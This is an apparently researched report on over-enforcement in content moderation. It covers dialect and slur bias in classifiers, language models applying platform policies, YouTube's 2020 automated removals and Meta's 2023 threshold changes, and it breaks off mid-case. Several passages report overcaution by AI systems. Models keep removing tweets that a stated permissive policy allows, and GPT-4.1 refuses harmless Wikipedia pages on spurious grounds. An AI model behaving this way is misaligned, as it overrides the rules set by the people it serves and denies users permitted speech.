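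Checking a classifier's scores against labelled posts can also miss the problem, because the check relies on the same flawed labels. If a second group of reviewers judges a sample of A's removals and reads the dialect as the annotators did, A's measured precision will be 100% even though its true precision is 80%.

Accurate labels reduce the problem without removing it. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) notes that a model trained on perfect annotations may still learn and amplify a misleading correlation. If a word occurs mostly in abusive training posts, the model can reduce its errors by treating the word as evidence of abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research from 2018 that found this effect with identity terms, which are words for groups such as religious or sexual minorities. The researchers proposed testing for it with artificial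 sentences whose wording they could control.

### Tweets in African American English

The best-known evidence of biased labels concerns African American English. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues examined widely used hate-speech datasets and found that surface markers of the dialect were correlated with toxicity labels. Models they trained on the datasets were up to two times more likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or came from someone who identified as African American, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* cites research from the same year in which a classifier wrongly flagged as many as 46% of the harmless posts written in the dialect.

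Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked whether the problem was confined to a few badly made datasets. They trained classifiers on five sets of annotated tweets and compared the predictions for tweets in African American English and Standard American English. The classifiers from all five datasets labeled the African American English tweets abusive at substantially higher rates.

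A difference in rates doesn't prove error by itself, since one sample of tweets might contain more abuse than another. An experiment by Sap and colleagues avoids this problem by holding the text constant. Annotators who were told which dialect a tweet was probably in were significantly less likely to label it offensive, so at least part of the bias came from what annotators knew about the tweet.

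Toxicity labels also depend on who the annotators are. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2021) compared toxicity ratings with annotators' identities and attitudes. Annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more lenient towards anti-Black language and more often rated African American English as toxic. When a platform averages all the ratings into a single label, this disagreement is no longer visible.

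Researchers have tried to correct the labels and the models. The simplest correction is to tell annotators about dialect, but *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that this can reinforce their prejudices. The survey also describes work that used GPT-3, an early large language model, to convert tweets from a Black-oriented to a White-oriented dialect as a step towards correcting their labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* uses adversarial training, which penalises a classifier if its internal representation of a post reveals the dialect. Another method in the survey reduced bias against Black-oriented tweets in models trained on two datasets. It adjusted for the whole vocabulary, but its developers measured only racial bias, so its effect on other groups is unknown.

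### Reclaimed slurs and Perspective API

Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, brought classifiers of this kind to many platforms. In a case study in *Annotators with Attitudes*, the API's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale than to those of other annotators.

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test because the same word can be an insult or an expression of solidarity, depending on who uses it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested Perspective API and eight newer systems on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which they call the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. Nearly all the posts came from Twitter or from DynaHate, a hate-speech dataset. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed, after being told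 to assume that the author belonged to that community. A majority of annotators judged the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts.

Chance and Chang counted a post as derogatory if Perspective API gave it a score of at least 0.7 for "identity attack". By this measure, Perspective API was among the weakest systems at recognising reclaimed use. The test is somewhat unfair, since the service scores toxicity and has no category for reclaimed language. But a platform that removed posts scoring 0.7 or higher would make the same mistakes even if its own rules allowed reclaimed language.

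### The breast cancer picture and its repair

Facebook's removal of the Brazilian user's breast cancer picture in 2020 could have happened even if annotators had made no mistakes. A visible nipple is good evidence of a violation in most of a nudity classifier's training pictures, so a classifier that cannot use the text in a picture will tend to remove this one. The Oversight Board noted that such errors fall mainly on women, because the rule treats male and female nipples differently.

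Meta later reported that it had improved Instagram's ability to recognise a breast cancer context from text in a picture, so some posts that software would previously have removed went to human reviewers. The change gave the system information it had lacked, without requiring a higher threshold for nudity in general, but it covers only the exception that someone had complained about.

### Giving the written policy to a language model

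A large language model seems to avoid both problems. A platform can put its policy, with all the exceptions, into the model's instructions and later change the rule by editing the text, without new labels. The model can also read the words in a picture. However, its developers have already trained it to treat some content as unsafe, and that training may conflict with the platform's policy.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested this on Bluesky, a social network that makes its posts and moderation labels public. They assembled four sets of 1,000 posts:

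- a random sample of all posts
- posts that Bluesky had labelled for moderation, balanced across nine categories such as "porn", "threat" and "rude"
- unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones
- posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities

Two of the researchers independently judged every post using Bluesky's official definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. They found violations in 2.7% of the random posts and in 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled. The second figure suggests that the platform itself flags too much in some categories. Bluesky allows consensual adult sexual content if it carries a label, so a flag does not always lead to removal.

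The researchers gave the models increasing amounts of policy text. The shortest version had only the label definitions, 242 words in all. Longer versions added Bluesky's community guidelines, detailed rules about what each label covers, or both. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, bringing it closer to the human rate. They also raised the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by up to 25%.

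Even with the full policy, many of the flags on random posts were wrong. The table gives the reported scores for three models and Bluesky's own system, and roughly how many errors each would have made if 27 of the 1,000 posts were violations.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Permitted posts flagged | Violations missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 15 | 9 | 24 |
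| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 35 | 11 | 46 |
| Bluesky's system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

Majumdar and colleagues emphasise that Gemini, the best model, nearly tripled the F1 score of Bluesky's system, but the two made about the same number of errors. Gemini caught about 15 more violations and wrongly flagged about 15 more permitted posts, so which is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. The sample also contained so few violations that a few posts could change the ranking.

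None of these three models flagged anything from the verified organisations when given the full policy. Models built for safety did worse. Llama Guard 4, which Meta developed to screen conversations with AI systems, flagged 15% of the organisations' posts under its own list of harms and 4.5% when given Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the related general-purpose model, flagged 2%. Shieldstral, a safety model designed to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts, and only 7% of those flags were correct.

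The researchers also replaced the detailed rules with examples of past decisions, ten for each label. Gemini did about as well with typical examples as with the full policy. Gemma found more violations, with recall rising from 0.67 to 0.92, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. When the examples were the past posts most similar to the one under review, models flagged too many posts, especially as "rude". Since most of the examples were violations, a model may treat resemblance to them as evidence of a violation, much as a conventional classifier does.

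### When definitions leave the decision unchanged

Chance and Chang's results on policy text were less encouraging. They tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model they call WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). They measured how well each system agreed with the community's judgements using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system and at most 0.04.

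WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. This is weaker evidence of over-enforcement than it seems, because WildGuard's developers built it to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, and the researchers counted a "harmful request" flag as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. Llama Guard 3 put most reclaimed and most derogatory posts in its hate category, although the written definition of that category covers only content that demeans or dehumanises people.

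Next, the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. F1 scores for detecting reclaimed use rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. ShieldGemma, which outputs the probability that a post breaks a stated policy, received an extra sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the falls were nearly equal (0.15 and 0.13). The extra sentence therefore made the model more lenient towards both kinds of post, largely as a higher threshold would.

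ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64 as a result. But about 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a system that labeled every post reclaimed would have an accuracy of about 59% and an F1 score of about 0.74. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with the definitions, were more accurate than that.

The models' explanations changed more clearly than their decisions. When given the definitions, models used words such as "identity", "pride" and "camaraderie" to explain why a slur was reclaimed. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer instructions, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why an n-word post was derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that the definitions gave models a vocabulary for justifying either decision. This evidence is suggestive, but a model's explanation may not show how it reached its decision.

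The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the definitions. The annotators had assumed that each author belonged to the community. The longer instructions told the models to assume this too, but the shorter ones didn't. Some of the changes may therefore come from information about the speaker rather than the definitions. That would fit the 2019 experiment, in which information about dialect changed annotators' judgements of the same tweets.

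### Resistance to a more permissive policy

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tested whether a platform can override a model's default behaviour in *Alignment Inertia*. They used two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, and 500 tweets from an existing dataset, whose annotators had labelled 150 of them hate speech, 200 offensive and 150 neither. They first asked each model whether to remove or allow each tweet, without giving it a policy. Llama removed 74.6% of the tweets and Mistral 82.8%.

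They then gave the models a permissive policy that banned only explicit dehumanisation based on characteristics such as race or religion. It expressly allowed crude language and slurs without dehumanising intent. Llama reversed 50.9% of its earlier removals and Mistral 73.4%. These figures overstate how often the models failed to follow the new policy, because they include tweets labelled hate speech, which should still be removed under the researchers' own mapping, so the other two groups of tweets are more informative.

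| Tweets the model had removed at first | Llama still removed | Mistral still removed |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 33.0% | 18.2% |
| Neither hateful nor offensive | 25.5% | 11.5% |

Under the researchers' mapping, each of these removals is over-enforcement because the policy in the model's instructions allowed the tweet. The models' confidence also seemed fairly high. When they kept their original decision, including in cases labelled hate speech, Llama gave that decision an average probability of 80% and Mistral 63%.

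Barreto and colleagues found a similar pattern with health claims. Their permissive policy allowed contested and unproven claims and banned only those that contradict established science. Under this policy, Llama still removed 23% of the true claims it had first removed, and Mistral still removed 8%.

Further training did not reliably help. Training the models on 1,500 tweets labelled according to the permissive policy raised Llama's overall reversal rate to 60.6% but lowered Mistral's to 64.0%. These figures also include tweets that should have stayed down, so they are a poor measure of over-enforcement.

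The exact numbers are uncertain for two reasons. The tweets come from a 2017 dataset that *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* also used to study dialect bias, so some of the "offensive" labels may be wrong. The study's initial instructions, as printed, also tell the model to review a "health claim" even when the text is one of these tweets. If the models received that wording, it may have affected which tweets they removed at first. The result also may not hold for larger models, which may follow instructions better.

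### Applying one criterion at a time

A model may score well on an ordinary benchmark by detecting that a post is generally unpleasant, without identifying which part of a policy it breaks. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, designed a test for this using three separate criteria. The *appearance* criterion covers prominent offensive wording but excludes mild, joking or quoted uses. The *intention* criterion covers the author's harmful intent but excludes reporting and criticism. The *demonstration* criterion covers usable instructions for causing harm.

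The researchers needed to know the right answer under each criterion for thousands of texts. They had GPT-4.1 rate every text from 0 to 10 on six features, without seeing the criteria, and converted the ratings into labels by fixed formulas. A text breaks the intention criterion, for example, if

f₂ > 3 and f₃ > 3 and f₃ − f₆ > 2,

where f₂ measures how far the text concerns a harmful topic, f₃ how far the author approves of or urges the act, and f₆ how neutral the author's stance is. The last condition protects a journalist who quotes a threat, because the high score for neutrality cancels out the approving language in the quotation.

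GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and a small Qwen model were tested on four datasets. Under the appearance criterion, the models found most of the violations but also flagged many texts that the criterion excludes. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, they caught between 83% and 94% of violations, but their overall accuracy was only 57% to 63%, and most errors were false positives. Under the intention criterion, the same models often missed violations. On Civil Comments, Gemini caught only 25% of them and GPT-5.2 only 33%. The models relied too much on offensive wording and overlooked hostility that was expressed politely, so excessive strictness alone does not explain their errors.

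The study also tested texts that break one criterion but not another. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" expresses harmful intent but contains no instructions, so it breaks the intention criterion but not the demonstration criterion. Llama flagged it under both. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the four models judged both criteria correctly for only 6% to 17% of the texts that broke just one of them.

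The labels may be a weakness because they depend on another language model's ratings and on thresholds the researchers chose. Five human annotators checked 200 texts, and their majority vote agreed with the labels in 82% of cases for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. Some apparent false positives under the appearance criterion may therefore be errors in the labels. But the check deliberately included many difficult texts, and label errors at that rate cannot fully explain an error rate of about 40% on Civil Comments.

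### Changes that nobody announced

When a platform relies on an outside company's model, the model's behaviour may also change over time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tracked several models during the summer of 2025. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and regularly asked each model to repeat them. They also submitted the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that scores text for categories such as hate and violence.

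GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests, GPT-5 refused 1.2%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 2.4% of the pages, and 81.5% of its flags were for violence. One flagged text described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, and another concerned human rights violations in Turkmenistan. OpenAI distinguishes extremely graphic violence from neutral accounts of violence in context in its description of the service, so these flags conflict with the stated rule.

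Some refusal rates changed suddenly. GPT-4.1's rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between August 18 and September 1, with no announced policy change. GPT-5's rate for abortion pages rose from 0% to 20% in early September, though only two pages accounted for the change. When the researchers repeated some requests 100 times with GPT-4.1, it refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular checks. One request per page is therefore not enough to distinguish a policy change from chance.

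Dai and colleagues mostly tested whether a model would repeat a text, which is a different task from judging the text against a platform's policy. According to the models' explanations, many refusals also had little to do with the text's subject. GPT-4.1 cited the page's length in nearly 70% of its refusals, even though it repeated hundreds of longer pages. The results for the moderation endpoint are more relevant here because platforms can use it to screen posts.

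### Why the studies disagree about policy text

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that detailed policy text reduces unnecessary flagging and brings models closer to human judgement. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change a model's justification more than its decision. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions do, because a longer policy can reduce flagging without helping a model to distinguish permitted posts from violations. ShieldGemma became more lenient towards both kinds of post, but its F1 score still rose. The same thing could have happened on Bluesky, where over 97% of random posts were permitted and the models flagged too many of them. A model can raise its F1 score there simply by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a post.

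Llama Guard 4 provides better evidence that policy text can improve a model's judgement. When it received Bluesky's policy, its precision on random posts rose from 0.09 to 0.16 and its recall from 0.42 to 0.50. A higher threshold alone could not have increased the number of violations caught. Part of the gain probably came from telling the model which categories the test would use, since its own list of harms differs from Bluesky's.

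The tasks also differ in how much a written rule can help. Most of Bluesky's labels concern nudity, sex, self-harm or gore, which a model can usually detect from the post itself. Whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who wrote the post, and no definition can provide that information. The Bluesky results were less consistent for labels that depend on similar judgements. Two models often disagreed about whether a post was "rude" or safe, and when two of the researchers reviewed those disagreements, they agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases.

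Differences between the models explain less. The general-purpose models that Chance and Chang tested date mostly from 2024, and newer ones may handle definitions better, but they do not reliably avoid the problem. GPT-5.6 had the lowest precision of the main models in the Bluesky study, and GPT-5.2 still flagged too many jokes and quotations in Zhang and colleagues' work.

The labels may matter more. On Bluesky, the researchers and the models they tested applied the same official definitions, so a model could do well by interpreting those definitions as the researchers did. For the slurs, the labels came from members of the communities concerned. If the Bluesky researchers misread some posts from an unfamiliar community, a model that misread them in the same way would score higher, as classifier A did in the invented test. Majumdar and colleagues did not examine whether their results were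 biased against particular groups. The differences in task and labels are probably the main explanation, but confirming this would require testing the same models on both sets of posts.

By the three-question test, the dialect studies show a proxy failure in the laboratory. Developers trained classifiers to match annotators' labels, the classifiers did so, and as a result they wrongly flagged harmless tweets. None of these studies counted removals on a live platform. The language models' errors, like the breast cancer removal, seem to be faults in applying a rule, since nothing in the evidence links them to an effort to improve a particular number.

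## YouTube's switch to automated removal in 2020

In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube reduced staffing at its offices and used software for some of the work its reviewers had done. It warned that it might remove some permitted videos as a result, and later described its choice as over-enforcement. Its published figures don't show how many permitted videos it removed.

### When a flag became a removal

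Before the pandemic, software that detected a potentially harmful video normally sent it to a reviewer, who decided whether it broke the rules. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. Under this arrangement, a platform can let its software flag videos broadly, because a false alarm takes up only some of a reviewer's time. Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* acknowledged that the company had deliberately set its systems to find content that might break the rules, and that the systems were not always as accurate as people.

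In March 2020, YouTube announced that its systems would start removing some videos without human review. Wrong removals would rise even if the classifier and its threshold stayed the same, because the systems would remove some videos that a reviewer would have cleared.

Suppose software flags 100 videos, 70 of which break the rules, and the remaining reviewers can check only 40, picked at random. If YouTube leaves the other 60 up, it misses about 42 violations. If it removes them all, it takes down about 18 permitted videos. Removal is the better choice if a missed violation is at least 43% as bad as a wrong removal. If only 20 of the 100 flagged videos broke the rules, a missed violation would have to be at least four times as bad as a wrong removal to justify removing all 60. The better choice therefore depends on how often the flags are correct, and YouTube gave no figure for that.

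In August YouTube said it had faced a choice between under-enforcement and over-enforcement. Limiting enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle would have kept accuracy high but left more violations online. YouTube chose to "cast a wider net" and, for violent extremism and child safety in particular, accepted lower accuracy to remove as many violations as possible. The videos it removed in these areas included dares, challenges and other innocently posted material that might endanger minors.

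### The figures for the first half of 2020

Most of the figures below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020). The success rates are YouTube's own, and those for violent extremism come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Second quarter ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
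| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 1.9 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 2.0 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 3.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Removals for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 | 3.5 |

TheWrap puts removals in the first quarter at 5.6 million, which fits better with YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled.

YouTube also reported that removals more than tripled for material its systems suspected of being tied to violent extremism or potentially harmful to children. The increase was probably smaller across the whole child-safety category. TheWrap reports that removals in that category only doubled, and Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* puts them at 3.8 million in the second quarter. Child-safety and extremism removals combined would then have risen by a factor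 of about 2.2, so YouTube may have been describing a narrower group of videos.

### What the appeals can show

The 161,000 reinstated videos equal about 1.4% of the 11.4 million removals. This is a rough minimum for the share of wrong removals, since it leaves out permitted videos whose owners didn't appeal or lost their appeals. It is rough because YouTube had removed some of the reinstated videos in the previous quarter, and didn't reinstate some of the videos it removed in June until after the quarter ended. Reviewers may also have reinstated a few videos that did break the rules.

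The count of reinstatements can also be wrong. Google's log of corrections, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, shows that a bug inflated the count for July to September 2023. Google cut the figure by 15%, from 31,183 to 26,483.

People who appeal are not a random sample, so the 50% success rate of appeals cannot be applied to all removals to conclude that 5.7 million were wrong. Someone who knows that a video was harmless has more reason to appeal than someone who knowingly broke a rule. YouTube removed 3.2 million videos as spam that quarter, according to Axios, and a spammer can often upload another video more easily than defend the old one.

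The size of this effect is easy to work out. Let w be the share of removals that are wrong, and let k be how many times likelier the owner of a wrongly removed video is to appeal than the owner of a rightly removed one. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the success rate s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = k × w / (1 − w).

With s at 50%, this simplifies to w = 1 / (1 + k).

| How much likelier owners of wrongly removed videos are to appeal (k) | Share of removals that are wrong (w) | Wrong removals |
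|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% | 5.7 million |
| 4 times | 20% | 2.3 million |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.1 million |
| 49 times | 2% | 0.2 million |

The extrapolation to 5.7 million assumes that k is 1. The true share could be above 50% if most people whose harmless videos were removed didn't appeal. YouTube's figures don't include an estimate of k, so they are consistent with almost any share from 1.4% upwards.

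They are better evidence that wrong removals became more common. Reinstatements rose about twice as fast as removals. If k stayed the same, the rise in the success rate from 25% to 50% means the odds of a removal being wrong tripled. With k at 9, for instance, the share of wrong removals would have risen from 3.6% to 10%.

But k may have changed, because YouTube stopped issuing strikes for most unreviewed removals. Strikes are penalties that can eventually lead YouTube to remove a user's channel, so people with weak cases had less reason to appeal when there was no strike to overturn. That alone could have raised the success rate, but it probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since people appealed nearly the same share of removals in both quarters, about 2.7% and 2.9%.

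### The violative view rate

YouTube's measure of success is the *violative view rate*, its version of prevalence. Google's *Transparency Report* defines it as the estimated share of views that go to videos that break YouTube's rules, excluding spam. YouTube has tracked it since 2017 and began publishing it in 2021. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* called it "the primary metric used to measure our responsibility work".

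According to *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, YouTube groups views by the videos' classifier scores and draws a random sample from each group for reviewers to judge. Barnett illustrates this with an invented population and a daily sample of 4,000 views, a size in line with YouTube's practice.

| Group | Share of all views | Share of the group's views that violate | Contribution to the overall rate | Views sampled |
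|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.50% | 0.05% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1.0% | 0.05% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5.0% | 0.05% | 256 |
| No score available | 4% | 0.25% | 0.01% | 234 |
| All views | 100% | | 0.20% | 4,000 |

Riskier groups are oversampled because their rates are harder to estimate. Each group's result is then weighted by its share of all views, so the oversampling doesn't distort the total. A single day's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, but averaging 91 days reduces this to below 0.006. That is consistent with the margin of error of about 0.01 points that YouTube reports for recent quarters.

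The rate is precise only in the statistical sense. Barnett did not assess the quality of the reviewers' judgements, and the journalist Daisuke Wakabayashi pointed out in 2021 that the rate depends on YouTube's own rulings, which were not independently audited. YouTube also declined to disclose how many total views violating videos had received. However, the rate includes views by people who stopped watching before the offending part, which makes it higher.

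Like prevalence on Facebook, the rate doesn't count the permitted videos that YouTube removes, so it gave YouTube no measure of the harm from removing more videos, though it should reflect the benefit.

The benefit is hard to see. In Barnett's figures, the rate was 0.19% in the first quarter of 2020 and 0.20% in the second, a difference well within the margin of error. It was 0.17% in the third quarter and 0.18% in each of the next two, the last of which ended in March 2021 and is the latest Barnett gives. YouTube has continued to report the measure, and according to Google's log, stricter rules on gambling raised it slightly in early 2025.

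The extra removals in 2020 may have helped even though the rate stayed flat. People may have uploaded more violating videos during lockdown, or the rate might have risen sharply if YouTube had left flagged videos online until a reviewer was free. But the rate may also have stayed flat because many of the extra videos removed were permitted or had few viewers.

The data also don't clearly show that YouTube achieved its aim of removing harmful videos quickly. In late 2019, 64.7% of removed videos first flagged by software had no views before removal, according to Google's log. Axios reports that in the second quarter of 2020, only 42% of all removed videos had no views. The two figures cover slightly different groups, and Axios's breakdown by number of views adds up to only 90%, but neither problem is big enough to explain the drop. YouTube's broader removals may have included many older videos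 that already had viewers.

### YouTube's defence and the return of reviewers

To limit the harm to users, YouTube issued no strikes for unreviewed removals unless it had very high confidence that a video broke the rules, so most people who lost a permitted video received no penalty on their channel. In March it had warned that staff shortages would delay appeals, but in August it said it had dedicated extra resources to reviewing them quickly. It gave no waiting times, so any improvement is hard to check. Faster reviews also help only users who appeal, and users appealed fewer than 3% of removals.

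The defence is strongest in the areas where YouTube accepted the most errors. A video that encourages children to try something dangerous can cause an injury that removing the video later won't undo, whereas YouTube can restore a harmless video it removed by mistake. This is a good reason to set a low threshold for removing videos to protect children. It is a weaker reason to do so for violent extremism, where automated systems may confuse propaganda with news reports or documentation that use the same footage.

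According to Tubefilter, which cites the news site Protocol, Facebook's removals of child sexual abuse material fell by almost half that quarter, and its removals of suicide-related content fell by 79%. Tubefilter interprets this as a decision to err towards removing less, whereas YouTube erred towards removing more. That is probably too simple, because Facebook had also announced that it would rely more on automation, and its removals of hate speech rose. But the falls suggest that YouTube was right to worry that it would miss serious violations without enough reviewers.

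By September, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) reports that Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, explained the move to the Financial Times by saying that machines could not be as precise as humans. He said YouTube had chosen to err on the side of protecting users, even if that meant removing more videos. He considered trained people especially important for nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment.

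Total removals later returned to a similar level. Raj (2026), in *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US*, reports 11.15 million removals from April to June 2026 and says software first detected about 99% of them. YouTube says it now combines automated detection with human review, so a high total or a high share of automated detection does not prove that the removals went unchecked.

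### Choosing which errors to make

In *Governing Online Speech*, the legal scholar Douek (2021) argues that every large platform makes the kind of decision YouTube made, though usually less visibly. Platforms make millions of moderation decisions each quarter, so even very accurate reviewers would make many mistakes, and reducing one kind of error without changing the technology usually increases the other. Douek therefore argues that platforms should decide, and say openly, what error rates are reasonable and which errors they prefer.

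One of Douek's examples is Facebook's March 2020 ban on advertisements for medical masks, which was meant to stop people exploiting the pandemic. Facebook's software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for medical workers, while some scammers' advertisements continued to run. A stricter system would have stopped more scammers and probably more volunteers too.

Douek argues that no legal system guarantees an accurate decision, and that courts, like platforms, distribute errors through rules such as the burden of proof. This is her reply to the objection that freedom of speech belongs to individuals, so a platform shouldn't silence one person because its system works well on average. American free-speech law deliberately errs towards protecting speech, but Douek considers that impractical for platforms, where a missed violation can also harm people. She also thinks breaking up the largest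 companies wouldn't solve the problem, because the volume of online speech will keep growing however many platforms share it.

The argument shows that some wrong removals are unavoidable, but it doesn't justify any particular number. Douek also argues for proportionality, which requires a platform to use the least restrictive measure that achieves its purpose. YouTube had more options than it suggested. It had already said in March that it might keep some unreviewed videos out of search results, the homepage and recommendations. It could have done this with more of the flagged videos until a reviewer was free, and reserved automatic removal for the gravest risks. This would have protected viewers less than removal did, because people could still have reached the videos through direct links.

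Douek thinks the choice between the two errors was unusually easy during the pandemic, because platforms that moderated far less would soon have filled with spam and harmful misinformation. This is a persuasive argument against moderating very little, but it doesn't establish how much YouTube should have removed. Douek also criticises platforms for failing to explain fully how they chose between the two errors.

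### Whether this was a Goodhart failure

YouTube called the violative view rate its primary metric and had tracked it for years, which is some evidence that the rate was a target. But nothing shows that the company switched to automated removal to lower it. YouTube said it switched because it was short of reviewers, and the rate did not improve when removals roughly doubled. The rate also stayed at 0.17% to 0.18% after reviewers began to return and removals fell to about 9.6 million by early 2021. If wrong removals had been keeping the rate low, it should have been harder to hold down once reviewers returned.

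The episode is better described as an openly chosen trade-off. YouTube predicted that it would wrongly remove some content, named the areas where it would accept more of these errors, and gave a reason. A company can openly pursue a bad target, so announcing the choice doesn't rule out a Goodhart failure, but YouTube had at least considered the harm that its main metric left out.

YouTube did not publish an estimate of that harm, so nobody outside the company could judge whether the tradeoff was a good one. Making the estimate would have taken little work. If reviewers had checked a random sample of 4,000 removed videos, about as many as they review in a day to measure the violative view rate, YouTube would have known the share of wrong removals to within about 1.5 percentage points.

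## Meta's lower removal thresholds during the Israel–Gaza war

In 2020 YouTube removed videos that it would normally have sent to a reviewer. Meta went further in October 2023 and lowered the confidence scores at which its classifiers removed posts. On October 7, Hamas led attacks from Gaza that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Israel responded with a military campaign that had killed more than 18,000 people in Gaza by mid-December, according to UN figures based on data from Gaza's health ministry. Violent and graphic posts surged on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta lowered the thresholds for four policies: violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment.

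According to the Oversight Board, the change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. Meta called it temporary but had not restored the earlier thresholds by December 11, 2023. The Board did not publish the old or new thresholds or the number of additional posts removed.

Meta told the Board that it had put safety first, to avoid leaving up violations that might otherwise go undetected or that it lacked the reviewers to check.

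To limit the harm from wrong removals, Meta withheld strikes when it used match banks to remove copies of known videos. In describing this waiver, the Board doesn't mention removals based on a classifier's score, the kind that lower thresholds increase. The Board thought withholding strikes helped but was not enough, because people still lost posts that documented the war.

### A stricter filter for Palestinian comments

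Meta also changed the filters that hide comments on Instagram. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), which drew on internal documents, reported that managers first tightened these filters as hateful comments surged. Such comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta tightened the filters again, but only there. Some employees objected that the company had promised to apply its policies equally around the world.

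According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more of the Palestinian comments broke the rules, so Meta had to lower the threshold there to match the results in other regions.

A higher rate of violations is a questionable reason for a lower threshold. If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, a region with more violations will already have more comments with high scores, and the same threshold will hide more of them. Suppose two regions each produce 1,000 comments, and the software hides 20 in each that are very likely to break the rules. In the first region, each of the other 980 has a 1% chance of being a violation, so about 1% of the comments still visible break the rules. In the second region, 50 of the other 980 have a 30% chance and the rest have a 1% chance, so about 2.5% of the visible comments break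 the rules. To match the first region's rate, the company has to hide all 50, including about 35 permitted comments. A comment with a 30% score would have stayed visible in the first region.

Two other reasons could justify a stricter filter. A missed violation may be more dangerous in one place than in another, for instance if it could incite violence nearby. The classifier may also have scored Palestinian violations too low, since the Journal reported that Meta's tools had struggled with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic. But a classifier that makes errors with a dialect may also score harmless comments too high, and a lower threshold then hides more of them. In a December 2023 letter to Meta, Senator Warren's office cited a report in The Intercept that Instagram had labelled the Palestinian flag emoji "potentially offensive" and hidden comments containing it.

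### The Al-Shifa video

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision (2023) concerns a video that an Instagram user posted in the second week of November 2023. The video showed the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. People, including children, lay injured or lifeless on the ground, and one child who appeared to be dead had a severe head injury. The caption, in Arabic and English, blamed the Israeli army and tagged human rights and news organisations.

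1. Meta's automated systems removed the video under the policy on violent and graphic content.
2. The user appealed to Meta, which automatically rejected the appeal because its classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules.
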